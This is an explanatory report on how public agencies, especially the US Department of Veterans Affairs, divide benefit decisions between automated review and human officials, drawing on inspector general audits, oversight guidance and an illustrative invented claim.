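# How public agencies divide decisions between automated review and human officials

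## How is an official decision divided between software and people?

An administrative decision is a public body's legally binding decision about what a particular person or firm may have or must do, such as granting a disability benefit or refusing a building permit. Traditionally, an official reads a file and applies the law to it. In many agencies, software now does part of that work, and for some cases all of it. This practice predates the current interest in AI. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023) cites a 1991 account of partly automated social security in the UK and a 2002 account of Dutch systems that processed minor traffic offences and student grants with no official taking part.

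Many arrangements fall between decisions handled only by people and decisions handled only by software. Roehl, who interviewed 43 insiders of Danish public administration, describes a continuum. At one end, software collects data and presents it to an official. Further along, it also suggests a decision, and at the other end it makes the decision.

In an automated review, software checks a case against rules or a model, either before an official examines it or instead of an official. How the review ends matters a good deal to the applicant. The five possible outcomes are easiest to see in a single claim.

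### One claim, from filing to appeal

Frank Holt, an invented claimant, is a former army driver who asks for disability compensation. He says he damaged his right knee when he fell from a truck during his service. His agency is also invented. Its steps roughly follow those that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) publishes for its own claims, and its software resembles the VA system described in *VBA Automation Helps Serve Veterans More Efficiently & Equitably* (Gatti, 2024). The agency pays if the knee condition stems from Holt's service, and it pays more if the knee bends less.

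In the first step, intake, the agency receives Holt's form, matches it to the right person and works out which benefit he wants. It then gathers his service records, hospital notes and perhaps letters from a private doctor. At VA, gathering evidence is usually the longest step, and a claim goes back to it if the claimant sends in more evidence later.

The next step is to check whether the file contains enough evidence to decide if Holt is entitled to the money. For a knee claim, the agency wants a diagnosis, some record of the fall and a recent measurement of how far the joint bends. If the measurement is missing, the agency cannot decide yet and needs a doctor to take it.

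Once the file has enough evidence, the agency can evaluate the claim. Some of this is close to arithmetic, such as grading a knee that bends only 40 degrees. Other questions require judgment, such as whether a fall at 24 caused arthritis at 55. Two doctors may disagree about that, and somebody has to decide which opinion to accept.

Drafting turns the evaluation into a proposed result with reasons, and approval makes it binding. People divided the work this way without software. Pender County, North Carolina's guide to the VA process for local veterans describes one staff member who recommends a decision and a separate step of review and final approval. After approval, the agency sends notice, a letter stating Holt's grade, his monthly payment and the date it starts. If he thinks the decision is wrong, he can appeal, and someone looks at the claim again.

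Software can take part in any of these steps. End-to-end automation means that software handles a case from application to notice of decision.

### Five ways an automated review can end

Suppose Holt's file is complete, with the diagnosis, an army report of the fall, a doctor's opinion that the fall caused the condition, and last month's measurement of 40 degrees. The agency's rules allow only one grade on those facts. The software approves the claim and sends the letter without any official looking at the case, which is called an automatic grant. The software has established the facts, selected the rule and determined the result. People's role is limited to writing the rules beforehand, hearing Holt's appeal if he thinks the grade is too low, and possibly carrying out quality review, a later check of a sample of finished cases to measure errors.

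Now suppose that the army's medical records are missing, or that the agency turned down a claim for the same knee ten years ago. The software stops processing the claim and passes it to staff, which makes this a stopped case. The agency has not refused Holt's claim, and he may well win. An official still has to make the entire decision.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, lists as a common false assumption the belief that a system will hand over control when it meets something unusual. Unless its designers gave it an explicit way to defer, a program can register high uncertainty and carry on regardless. The briefing gives the example of a welfare system that finds a conflict between income records and the income a person declared. The system should alert an official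 and, where necessary, transfer the case, but whether it does depends on someone having anticipated that conflict.

If the only problem with Holt's file is that his knee was last measured six years ago, the sensible outcome is a medical referral, which is a request for an examination or a medical opinion when the file does not yet support a decision. The software identifies the gap in the evidence, and perhaps which examination would fill it, and a clinician measures the knee. The claim then returns with better evidence and can still end in any of the other outcomes.

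In the two remaining outcomes, an official and the software both work on the same file. In a prepared case, the software gathers and summarises the evidence but doesn't propose a result. Holt's official opens a document that lists the fall, the diagnosis and the measurements, and then evaluates the claim. The software has chosen which pages the official sees first, but the official makes every other decision. In a recommended decision, the software also proposes a result, such as "grant, lowest grade", sometimes with drafted reasons, and the proposal takes effect only when an official approves it. The reviewing official is the person who must examine the software's output and may change it. An override is a departure from the software's recommendation.

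None of these five outcomes is an automatic refusal. Agencies are much warier of letting software alone issue an adverse decision, which refuses, reduces or ends something that a person asked for or had. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) shows this pattern. It is a report to the US Congress from its advisory commission on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and it covers prior authorization, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment. States and health plans that use software for these decisions told the commission that their tools either approve a request or refer it to a clinician. However, one state reported automated refusals for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete request, with a notice telling the provider to resubmit.

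### Four functions that software can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), an older piece of engineering research, helps to place the five outcomes. It separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic. The question of whether a decision is automated therefore needs a separate answer for each function.

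In Holt's claim, acquiring information means fetching the army and hospital records. Analysis means finding the 40-degree measurement in them and comparing it with the scale. Selection means choosing a grade or refusing the claim, and carrying out the decision means sending the letter and the payment.

| Outcome | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
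| Automatic grant | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Stopped case | Software until it halts, then staff | Staff, with whatever the software has finished | Official | Staff, after the official decides |
| Medical referral | Software, then a clinician | Software finds the gap; the clinician examines | Nobody yet | Only the request for an examination goes out |
| Prepared case | Software | Software summarises; the official weighs | Official | Staff or software, after the official decides |
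| Recommended decision | Software | Software | Software proposes; the official decides | Staff or software, after approval |

Real systems are less tidy than the table. Software may choose to order a medical examination and then order it without involving an official, and Holt has to attend. In that case, all four functions are automated for the examination, even though the referral looks like a low degree of automation because nobody has decided the benefit claim.

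Preparing a case is also hard to separate from recommending a decision. A summary that prints "40 degrees" beside "lowest grade: 45 degrees or less" effectively recommends the lowest grade. The EDPS briefing similarly notes that even when a system only advises, the software has already selected which data to treat as relevant and drawn inferences from them before a suggestion appears. An official who receives a summary relies on those choices and may never open a page that the summary left out.

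Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. This matters most for recommended decisions. An official who receives "lowest grade" with a button marked "approve" is checking an answer, which calls for a different kind of attention than evaluating Holt's knee from the records. The four functions also do not capture legal authority. An approval that takes an official a few seconds may still be the act that binds the agency.

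### Rules, statistical models and generative AI

Three kinds of software do this work. Fixed rules are if-then statements that people write in advance, such as "if the knee bends 45 degrees or less, assign the lowest grade." Statistical models, which MACPAC calls predictive AI, find patterns in past cases and use them to predict something about a new one, such as how likely a file like Holt's is to need an examination. Generative AI produces new content, such as a summary of 300 pages of medical notes or a draft of the reasons for a decision.

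Most of the software in MACPAC's interviews was of the first kind, rules that apply clinical criteria. States used generative AI for supporting work, such as making faxed requests searchable or summarising clinical reviewers' notes. The same kind of software can lead to different outcomes. A rule can stop a case or grant it, and a statistical model can be the basis for a recommendation or only sort the queue. The kinds differ in how easily an outsider can check their work. Anyone with access to a rule can trace how it reached its result, but one state representative told MACPAC that AI is not auditable in the way that traditional prior authorization is.

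### Why agencies automate in stages

The usual reasons for automating, which Roehl collects from earlier research, are efficiency, speed, impartiality and equal treatment. Speed appeals to an agency with a backlog because each simple claim that software finishes frees an official to work on a harder one. MACPAC's interviewees made the same argument about requests for treatment. Some vendors report a median approval time of 29 seconds, though they have an incentive to quote their best figures.

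Agencies can get much of the time savings from automation without letting software decide anything. Gatti reported that in VA's tests, automatic retrieval of scanned medical images saved an average of 70 minutes per claim. Retrieval is purely acquisition, the first of the four functions, and leaves the judgment to the official. An agency can automate acquisition first and decide about the later functions afterwards. It can also automate by type of case, starting with conditions where the evidence is mostly numerical and leaving contested ones to staff.

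Software can treat like cases consistently, but it also repeats a mistake in every like case. A beneficiary advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in one state's algorithm had led to denials of care for large numbers of people. One careless official would be unlikely to harm as many. This is a reason to begin with a narrow class of claims, where an error reaches fewer people and staff have some chance of noticing it.

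The law also limits what agencies can automate. Where a statute requires an agency to consider individual circumstances, Roehl notes, the agency cannot leave the decision to a system that cannot depart from its guidelines. Lawyers call doing so fettering a discretion. Some statutes require a person to review refusals, and others attach safeguards to decisions made without real human involvement. Uncertainty about the law can limit automation as much as the law itself. When MACPAC reported, Medicaid had no federal rules specific to automated authorization, and some states and plans were reluctant to build systems that a later rule might force them to rebuild. Smaller health systems, many of them rural, also lacked the money and staff for such systems.

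According to the EDPS briefing, it is another false assumption that machines and people will make up for each other's weaknesses if machines take the routine cases and people take the difficult ones. Most staged designs rest on this idea. But officials may trust an opaque system too much or hesitate to overrule it when it is wrong, and a badly designed combination can be both as slow as people and as inflexible as machines. Dividing the work does not guarantee the expected benefits, and most of the difficulty falls on the reviewing official.

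### When a person's review is meaningful

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS briefing describes operators who defer to the system because it seems more expert than they are, and others who fear the consequences of overruling a recommendation that turns out to be right. The briefing argues that if an official approves "lowest grade" mainly because the software produced it, the process is in effect automated. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such human decisions.

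Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result from the software. This definition concerns what the official is able to do, so an official who agrees with the software a hundred times in a row may have reviewed every case properly, if the software was right each time. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

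The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy regulators, sets out the conditions in more detail in its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). It prefers the word "oversight" and reserves "human review" for a second look at a decision already made. Under the resolution, overseers should be free to act without fear of repercussion and should know whether their job is to check a finished decision, to accept or change a recommendation, or to treat the output as one input among many. They also need expertise in the subject and in the system's weak points. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns similar conditions into points an agency can check, including whether the official's task description states that overriding the system is possible, whether there is a maximum workload for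 each shift, and whether an official who suspects a wider fault can halt the whole system without reprisal.

To meet these conditions in Holt's case, the reviewing official needs the underlying records as well as the proposed grade, enough knowledge of knees to notice an odd measurement, and time to read the doctor's notes. The Assembly's resolution adds that an overseer may sometimes need to ask the person concerned clarifying questions, so the official might need to telephone Holt about the fall. The resolution also calls for the review to happen while the official can still prevent harm. If Holt's payments stop in March and an official first opens the file in June, Holt has already gone three months without the money.

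There is no such moment in an automatic grant, because no official opens the file. When decisions are too fast or too numerous for anyone to monitor each one, the resolution suggests other methods, such as analysing samples. If the software has placed Holt one grade too low, the error will be found only if his case is sampled or he notices it and appeals.

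## Which cases does software finish, and which does it pass to a person?

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit, Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, to the spouses, children and parents of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. VA's software completes some of these claims with no official involved and passes the others to staff. VA's inspector general has examined in detail a sample of the claims the software completed, so this benefit is a good example for seeing how well an agency divides claims between software and staff.

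### How VA's software handles a survivor's claim

The survivor sends in an application form and the veteran's death certificate. The software opens a claim, extracts data from both documents and applies rules that VA staff wrote. These rules determine whether the veteran had qualifying service, whether the applicant is an eligible survivor, whether a service-connected disability (one that stems from military service) caused or contributed to the death, and when payments should start. If the claim satisfies every rule, the software writes the decision, authorises the payment and issues the letter. If the claim fails any rule, or the software cannot extract the data it needs, the claim goes to officials in Philadelphia.

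Kevin Friel, then deputy director of the VA service that runs the system, told Federal News Network that when the software completes a claim, the result is "always an award". Claims with a complete form and a death certificate had gone through in as little as four hours. Friel called this the best case and said VA got only a few such claims each evening. The software also rechecks waiting claims every night, so it can still automatically grant a claim in April that lacked a death certificate in March, once the certificate arrives.

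When staff handle a claim, the official who sets up a payment is not allowed to authorise it as well. An automatic grant has no such separation, so if the software misreads a death certificate, nobody later in the process can notice the error.

Agencies are drawn to automated review mainly because it is fast. GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that pending death-benefit claims fell from 29,299 in January 2025 to 9,349 in March 2026. VA credited both its use of staff and its automated tools, so the drop does not measure the effect of the software alone.

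### What the inspector general found in 160 automatic grants

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers the year to August 2024, when the software granted about 8,100 service-connected death claims. The review leaves out survivors who qualified because the veteran had a total disability rating or died from VA medical treatment. Reviewers sampled 80 grants that listed high blood pressure as a cause of death, because early testing had suggested more mistakes in those cases, and 80 grants involving all other causes. They checked each file against the law and VA's manual.

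The evidence supported the grant in most cases, but all 160 decisions broke the rules on listing evidence, and nine claims led to a wrong payment.

| Defect | Grants in the sample of 160 | Best estimate for all grants | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision does not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 | 7,969 |
| Letter omits findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | 7,166 | 7,020 |
| Internal summary sheet is in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 | 5,654 |
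| Payment is wrong | 9 | 418 | 189 |
| Value of wrong payments | | $6.7 million | $2.7 million |

The main text of the inspector general's report gives only the lower bounds for wrong payments, which are 2 percent of grants and $2.7 million. The best estimates are about 5 percent and $6.7 million. The office used the lower bounds because nine errors are too few for a precise estimate. Its 90 percent confidence interval for the number of wrong payments runs from 124 to 713.

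The sampling design adds to the uncertainty because each hypertension grant in the sample represented about 13 claims, while each of the others represented about 94. One more error among the others would therefore have raised the estimate by about 94 claims. VA objected that the inspector general had not explained how the two groups compared, and the inspector general replied that it had never concluded that hypertension claims were more prone to error. The published total is consistent with about five errors among the hypertension grants and four among the rest. If that is right, the error rates were roughly 6 and 5 percent, too close to tell apart in samples of this size.

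The software made four kinds of payment errors. It granted claims based on a condition unrelated to service, failed to verify that the applicant was eligible, set the wrong start date, or left out an extra amount for survivors who need a caregiver. Some of these errors underpay survivors, so the $6.7 million combines overpayments and underpayments.

An automatic grant can be wrong even when no rule fails. *VA Computer System Paid Out Millions in Improper DIC Benefits* (Lostritto, 2026) describes a veteran who died in 2023 of respiratory failure and chronic lung disease. The death certificate also listed pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs). VA had already accepted that the veteran's ordinary hypertension was service-connected. The software treated the two conditions as one and granted the survivor's claim. Only a medical opinion could have established a link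 between them, and nobody asked for one. By December 2024 the survivor had received more than $22,000.

An official might have made the same mistake, but could also have hesitated at the word "pulmonary". The software continued because the case was complete under its rules.

### Letters that leave out the reasons

Most of the defects were in the decisions and letters rather than the payments. Federal law requires VA to summarise the evidence it considered and to identify any findings in the claimant's favour. The automated decisions usually listed only the death certificate and left out other documents the software may have relied on, such as evidence that the applicant had been married to the veteran. The letters used descriptions such as "The application", without the form number or date of receipt that VA's manual requires. A survivor needs the date of receipt to check whether payments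 began when they should have.

The automated letters' omission of favourable findings matters more. A favourable finding is a fact that VA has settled in the claimant's favour, for example, that a death was service-connected. It binds later decision-makers unless they can show a clear and unmistakable error. A widow whose letter records that finding can point to it if VA later tries to end her payments. The automated letters had a section headed "Findings of Facts", but it typically referred readers to a generic attachment about the legal criteria.

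In April 2020, a month before VA staff say the rollout began, an analyst alerted the agency to part of this problem, reporting that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. VA closed the report the same month, reasoning that the letter would mention the application and the decision would mention the certificate. The same defect then appeared in thousands of decisions. Later quality reviews were unlikely to catch it because VA's checklist for automatic grants was weaker than the one for staff decisions.

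After the inspector general shared its findings in March 2025, VA dropped its requirement that decisions on survivors' benefits contain a long explanation. The software had almost never met this requirement, and staff often ignored it. The inspector general agreed that a short explanation is enough in many cases. But under the manual, officials should still add more where a decision needs it, and the software cannot identify those decisions.

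### VA's reply and the replacement system

VA only partly accepted the inspector general's recommendations. In its formal response in March 2026, it maintained that the automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements", although its own quality staff had agreed that there were errors. VA argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not specify whether they belong in the decision or in the letter. This is a fair point about where the findings should appear, but it does not justify treating a generic attachment as a finding about a particular veteran.

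VA planned to move to a new platform, Smart Pension Automation, in April 2026, and then to add dates of receipt and updated favourable findings to its letters by 31 October 2026. According to the online record of the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims*, the office closed two recommendations on 8 July, one on the quality checklist and one on consulting VA's lawyers. The recommendation to make the automated decisions and letters comply with the law was still open in late August. The reviewers had found similar errors in a check of 20 newer decisions from September and October 2025.

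### Why the findings do not show wrongful refusals

Most of the families were entitled to survivors' benefits and received a defective letter. Some accounts of the review exaggerated or misidentified the problem. The headline of Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) suggests that nearly every family received the wrong result.

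This software either grants a claim for the monthly benefit or passes it to an official, so only officials refuse claims. *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) reported that the overpayments might mean the software was also rejecting valid claims, and Lostritto repeated the warning, but the reviewers had sampled only grants. The inspector general had written that improper payments increase the risk that survivors "may not receive all benefits they are entitled to". Improper payments include underpayments, so a survivor can lose money through a grant with the wrong start date.

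VA's automated system for burial costs wrongly denied families reimbursement for transporting a veteran's body in an estimated 4,000 of 12,500 claims, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed* (2025).

### A missing reason to stop

The software was supposed to pay the burial and plot allowances itself and send transport costs to staff, because it could not read an itemised funeral bill. In January 2023 a change in the law extended transport payments to many more families. VA's burial-benefits service and its lawyers had both overlooked how far the change went, and nobody had written a rule to send the new cases to an official, so the software refused them. One widow or widower with a valid receipt waited until September 2023 for $655.

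It took months to discover that a rule was missing. VA added it in August 2023, and staff then went back over about 5,600 claims. A list of reasons for sending claims to a person grows as people discover cases it does not cover, and by November 2024 VA's list had 98.

The reviewers estimated that 83 percent of the burial claims contained an error and 16 percent left families underpaid, by about $1.9 million in total. The software did much better on simpler payments, which depend less on documents it could not read. It was right on about 90 percent of burial allowances and 95 percent of plot allowances.

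The form asked families whether they were responsible for transport costs, and some ticked "no" but enclosed a bill showing they had paid. The software accepted the "no". One manager said an official could have relied on the bill instead, but other staff disagreed, and VA's manual supported both views. A conflict between two documents is a sensible reason to stop a case, but software cannot detect the conflict if it can read only one of them.

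### Do staff make fewer mistakes?

An error rate of 5 percent is hard to judge without knowing how often officials make mistakes on similar claims. The nearest comparison is the VA Office of Inspector General's *Survivors Did Not Always Receive Accurate Retroactive Benefits for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation Claims* (2024), which examined claims staff processed in 2023 for the same benefit. Staff made mistakes in about 31 percent of the 1,669 grants, and about 17 percent left survivors underpaid, by $33.1 million in total. Staff did better on refusals, handling about 93 percent correctly, though that estimate rests on only 30 cases.

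Software made less than a third as many payment errors as officials, but the officials handled much harder claims. VA had previously denied every one of these claims, and survivors had reopened them after a 2022 law expanded eligibility. Officials often had to trace the right start date back to the original claim. One start-date mistake, covering nearly 32 years, cost a survivor $455,785. Reviewers interviewed 20 officials about the start-date rules, and 13 described the guidance as confusing, unclear or only somewhat clear.

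The software grants the claims that satisfy every rule and passes the rest to staff. Automatic grants would therefore have a lower error rate than staff decisions even if the software were no better than an official on any given claim. A fair test would give both the same claims.

Staff also sent defective letters. In about 350 of the 1,669 grants, the letter did not mention that the survivor might be owed more for earlier years. Officials had to paste in the right paragraph themselves and sometimes forgot. The automated letters left out favourable findings in almost nine in ten cases. Human omissions are harder to predict than the software's, and one correction to the software, if someone makes it, can fix every later letter.

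### The principle that automation "should not be end-to-end"

Section 701(b) of the PACT Act, the 2022 law that expanded eligibility, required VA to give Congress a plan for modernising its benefits computers and to describe how it would incorporate a list of principles. Two of these were that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that claims processors should continue to make the decisions that grant benefits. VA's death-benefit system appears to conflict with both.

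VA published its *PACT Act 701(b) 5-Year IT Modernization Plan* in March 2023 and added a supplement in December 2024. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, VA did not disclose in either document that software was granting some death benefits without human involvement. The office concluded that Congress might not fully understand what VA was doing.

VA relies on the act's wording in its defence. A week before the act became law, VA's lawyers advised that the principles were aspirational because they say "should" rather than "must", and the act requires VA only to describe how it intends to incorporate them. The lawyers also concluded that the section would not stop VA from paying certain survivors' benefits automatically. VA noted that Congress had already allowed it to pay some survivors without a formal claim, and that it had made end-to-end grants on those simpler grounds since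 2014. The *Department of Veterans Affairs Principles of Benefits Automation Act*, a bill from the same period, presented similar principles as the "sense of Congress", which lawmakers use for non-binding opinions.

The lawyers have a reasonable case that the principle does not forbid the system, but VA may still not have described the system properly. VA had a duty to explain how it would incorporate the principle, so it seems that it should have mentioned a system that already departed from that principle, whether or not the system was lawful.

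VA had acknowledged the practice publicly. When Federal News Network asked Friel whether a person ever needs to touch a claim, he said no, in the best case. But VA's statements to Congress had a different emphasis. In June 2023 testimony, the Department of Veterans Affairs (2023) described embracing automated "decision support tools" as a key principle of the section. In 2026, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI helps VA decrease claims backlogs, GAO warns of unintended consequences*, a VA official told a House subcommittee that AI was not making final decisions on claims. The head of a separate VA automation office told GovCIO that the office did no end-to-end automation. Both remarks can be true, because the death-benefit system applies fixed rules and belongs to another part of the department. A legislator who heard them could still have concluded that a person decides every claim.

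### Other ways to stop a case

Both of VA's systems use rules to identify the cases that need a person. An agency can also add stops that do not require it to predict which cases those will be.

Some cases go to a person through random selection. The software holds back a small share of the claims it was about to grant, and an official decides them from the full file. If a hidden fault affects 5 percent of grants, officials who examine 60 random cases have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example, assuming they recognise the fault whenever they see it. For a fault that affects 2.3 percent of grants, the lower bound for VA's payment errors, the chance is about 75 percent. Random selection does little to protect any particular applicant, since most faulty cases still go through, but it can reveal a mistake that nobody thought to look for.

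Officials can also select cases for review themselves. Someone who has seen three odd death certificates from the same hospital may want to read the next one, even if the software finds nothing wrong with it. This lets officials use knowledge that has not yet been made into a rule. It depends on their having time to look, and on their reaching the case before the software issues the grant, which may happen within four hours.

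Applicants may know better than anyone that their case is unusual. A form can include a free-text box for anything an official should consider, and the software can stop and pass the case on whenever someone writes in it. A family that ticked "no" for transport costs, but was unsure whether the question covered the funeral director's bill, could have said so there. The box would not have helped the survivor who was paid because of pulmonary hypertension and had no reason to suspect a mistake. If many applicants use the box for routine remarks, staff will have to read all of them.

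### Stopping a case when a model is unsure

Fixed rules give a yes or no. Statistical models and generative AI can also produce a score meant to show how likely an answer is to be correct. An agency may want to send every low-scoring case to an official, because it would then not have to list in advance the reasons for passing a case on.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested this idea on a different task. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sorted 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight setups of the model, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first. Their accuracy against human coders' labels was almost identical, between 68.2 and 70.3 percent. Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, sending any answer with a score below 0.99 to a person.

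The rule flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 percent of the answers, depending on the setup. With the default setup, it flagged 36 percent. The remaining answers were 83.6 percent accurate, compared with 69.6 percent for the full set, so the scores carried some useful information. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged almost nothing, and the remaining answers were barely more accurate than the full set. An agency that changed its prompt in this way could lose nearly all of its human review without changing the threshold.

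The result partly reflects how Yorke obtained the score. The method reads a probability at one point in the model's output, and when the model reasons first, that point may come before the final answer. The result does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident in general, and newer models may behave differently. No reviewers took part, so the study also did not measure how many flagged errors a person would have corrected. It supports a narrower practical conclusion, that a threshold must be retested whenever the setup changes.

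Comparing several versions of a model is not a safe substitute. On 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same answer, which differed from the human coders' answer. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, but a rule that stops a case only when versions disagree would have let all 191 answers through, including any the model got wrong.

### When is a human review worth its cost?

Even a reliable probability of error does not tell an agency where to set its threshold. That also depends on what a mistake costs, what a review costs and how many mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose that a review costs $100, that a wrong grant costs $10,000, and that reviewers catch 60 percent of wrong grants. If p is the chance that a particular grant is wrong, a review saves p × 0.6 × $10,000 on average, or $6,000 × p. It pays for itself when

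$6,000 × p > $100,

which means that p must exceed about 1.7 percent. In general, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the product of the catch rate and the cost of an error.

VA's estimated wrong-payment rate of 5 percent and its lower bound of 2.3 percent are both well above that threshold. Under these invented costs, reviewing every automatic grant would be worthwhile, but the agency would lose much of the time that automation had saved.

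A stop that separates risky claims from safe ones can make review worthwhile even when the average chance of error is below the threshold. Imagine 1,000 claims, of which 900 have a 0.5 percent chance of error and 100 have a 10 percent chance. The average is 1.45 percent, which is below the threshold. Reviewing all of them would cost $100,000 and save $87,000, while reviewing only the 100 risky claims would cost $10,000 and save $60,000.

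The threshold rises from 1.7 to 5 percent if automation bias leads officials to catch only 20 percent of wrong grants. It also rises, from 1.7 to about 3.3 percent, if reviewers wrongly overturn 1 percent of correct grants and each of those mistakes also costs $10,000.

This calculation includes the cost of wrong grants but not of underpayments, and it assigns no value to the weeks a bereaved family waits for a reviewer. A letter without favourable findings costs the agency nothing on the day it goes out. The law may also require a person to decide certain cases regardless of cost.

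The calculation also treats each error separately. If an official notices that rule-based software based a grant on the wrong kind of hypertension, the same error will recur until someone rewrites the rule. The value of that review includes the later errors it prevents, so some grants can be worth reviewing even when their individual risk is far below 1.7 percent.

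## Who decides that a medical opinion is needed?

VA's death-benefit software either grants a claim or passes it to staff. Its software for veterans' own disability claims can also send the veteran to a doctor. A medical referral leaves the claim undecided, but it affects how long the veteran waits, whether they must travel to an appointment, and what evidence the official will read. Omitting a referral can matter just as much. The survivor whose payments were based on pulmonary hypertension received them because nobody had asked for a medical opinion.

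A claims official, a doctor or software can decide whether a medical opinion is needed. When software decides, the result depends on a rule someone wrote earlier about how much medical evidence is enough.

### How VA's software tests the evidence

VA calls its system Automated Decision Support. The *Automated Decision Support (ADS) Quick Reference Guide*, a December 2022 leaflet from the Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of VA that pays benefits, lists asthma, migraine and hypertension among the eligible conditions. By April 2024, according to Gatti, the system could search for evidence on 171 diagnostic codes, the numbers VA assigns to medical conditions.

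The software first checks whether it can handle the claim. It passes the claim to staff if VA has refused a claim for the same condition before, if the veteran has a dishonourable discharge, or if the file lacks the medical records from their service. It also passes on claims for conditions that specialist staff handle, such as the nerve disease ALS. Many claims come from veterans who want to raise an existing rating, the percentage that sets their monthly payment. If the claim is for a new condition instead, the software also checks whether the veteran served in a place that allows VA to presume a link to toxic exposure.

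Next, the software searches the veteran's electronic file and the records of VA hospitals. In 2022 it could read more than 96 types of document, including treatment notes and reports of earlier examinations. It looks for diagnoses, symptoms and treatments that are relevant to the rating and lists them in a summary for the official.

The software then applies fixed rules to check whether this evidence is sufficient. Each condition has its own criteria, and the evidence must come from a set period. If the evidence is sufficient, the software marks the claim "Ready for Decision" and sends it to a rating official, who decides it. If not, the software orders an examination through the same system that staff use, sometimes within a day of VA setting up the claim.

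When a claim lists several conditions, the software orders an examination by itself only if it can process all of them. If a veteran claims asthma and a bad knee, and the software can process only the asthma, it may draft an examination request that an official has to complete and send. The official can then add the knee to the request, which could spare the veteran a second appointment. At the time of the Veterans Benefits Administration's training slides, *Automated Decision Support*, the software accepted such mixed claims only if they included asthma, sinusitis or rhinitis (an inflamed nose).

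| What the software finds | What it does | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| The claim fails an eligibility test | Stops the case | A claims official gathers evidence and decides whether to request an examination |
| It can process every condition, and the evidence is sufficient | Marks the claim "Ready for Decision" | A rating official decides the claim |
| It can process every condition, but the evidence falls short | Orders an examination | A doctor examines the veteran |
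| It can process only some of the conditions, and the veteran needs an examination | Drafts a request, if the mixture qualifies | A claims official completes and sends the request |

An official who receives a claim marked "Ready for Decision" must still read the evidence and can still ask for an examination, but nobody checks an automatic examination order before it goes out. If the software overlooks a recent test result, it may order an examination that the veteran doesn't need. If it mistakes some other number for a test result, it may mark a claim as ready when the veteran does need an examination, and the rating official has to notice the error.

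Officials do find such mistakes. Jason Anderson, a former VA rating official, told The War Horse, a military news outlet, that the system was "really hit or miss". It sped up his work, but he often had to find evidence it had missed, which he could do only for claims that reached him.

### How many blood pressure readings are enough?

VA began the project with hypertension because the rating depends on numbers and looked easy to automate. From December 2021, staff at its office in Boise, Idaho, used the software on claims from veterans who wanted a higher rating for the condition. *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), a review by the department's inspector general, examined 60 of the 183 claims the project had completed by September 2022. Officials had decided 16 of the 60 wrongly.

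The main cause was a disagreement about when an official could skip the examination. The rating depends on the veteran's "predominant" (most common) blood pressure, because a single reading may be unusually high or low. VA's manual called for three readings at a disability examination. But in December 2021 a leader of the automation project told the Boise office by email that one reading from the veteran's records was enough if it fit the other evidence and nothing suggested the veteran had been in distress when it was taken.

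Two months later, at the project's request, VA changed the manual so that it no longer required an examination if the file held "evidence that is otherwise adequate for rating purposes". The manual did not define "adequate". Officials told the inspector general's team that they would decide a claim differently depending on whether it came through the project. One quality reviewer treated a decision based on a single reading as an error, while another accepted a similar decision.

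One veteran's only reading from the relevant year was too low for a higher rating, and the official denied the claim without requesting an examination. VA OIG considered the denial premature because further readings might have supported the claim.

A simple calculation shows why the number of readings matters. Suppose that 30 percent of a veteran's readings are high enough for a higher rating and the rest are not. The predominant level is then too low, but an official who relies on one random reading will reach the wrong result 30 percent of the time. An official who takes three independent readings and follows the majority will be wrong when two or three of them are high:

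3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216,

or about 22 percent of the time. If only 10 percent of the veteran's readings are high, the risk falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent. Three readings help, but they help less with a borderline case. They also help less if a doctor takes all three on the same morning, since they are then not really independent.

VA's lawyers and doctors gave different answers about whether officials could rely on one reading. In December 2022 the lawyers, who had not consulted a doctor, advised that the law did not forbid it. They saw little risk because officials had to read the whole file anyway. The office responsible for compensation policy then asked VA's health service, which replied that one reading was not enough to establish the predominant level.

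In January 2023 the offices agreed to require three readings and reprogram the software to match, and that any veteran with fewer readings on file would get an examination. Quality staff then reviewed 35 automated claims that officials had rated on a single reading and found that 27 needed correction.

Neither figure shows that automation made decisions worse. The inspector general did not review a matching sample of ordinary hypertension claims, so nobody knows whether 16 errors in 60 was unusual. The 35 claims were also the ones most likely to be wrong under the three-reading rule. VA objected that its software had no direct link to the accuracy of officials' decisions. This is a reasonable point about the software, but the officials were following guidance that the project's leaders had written. One of the project's goals was to reduce unnecessary examinations, which gave those leaders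 a reason to prefer a low threshold.

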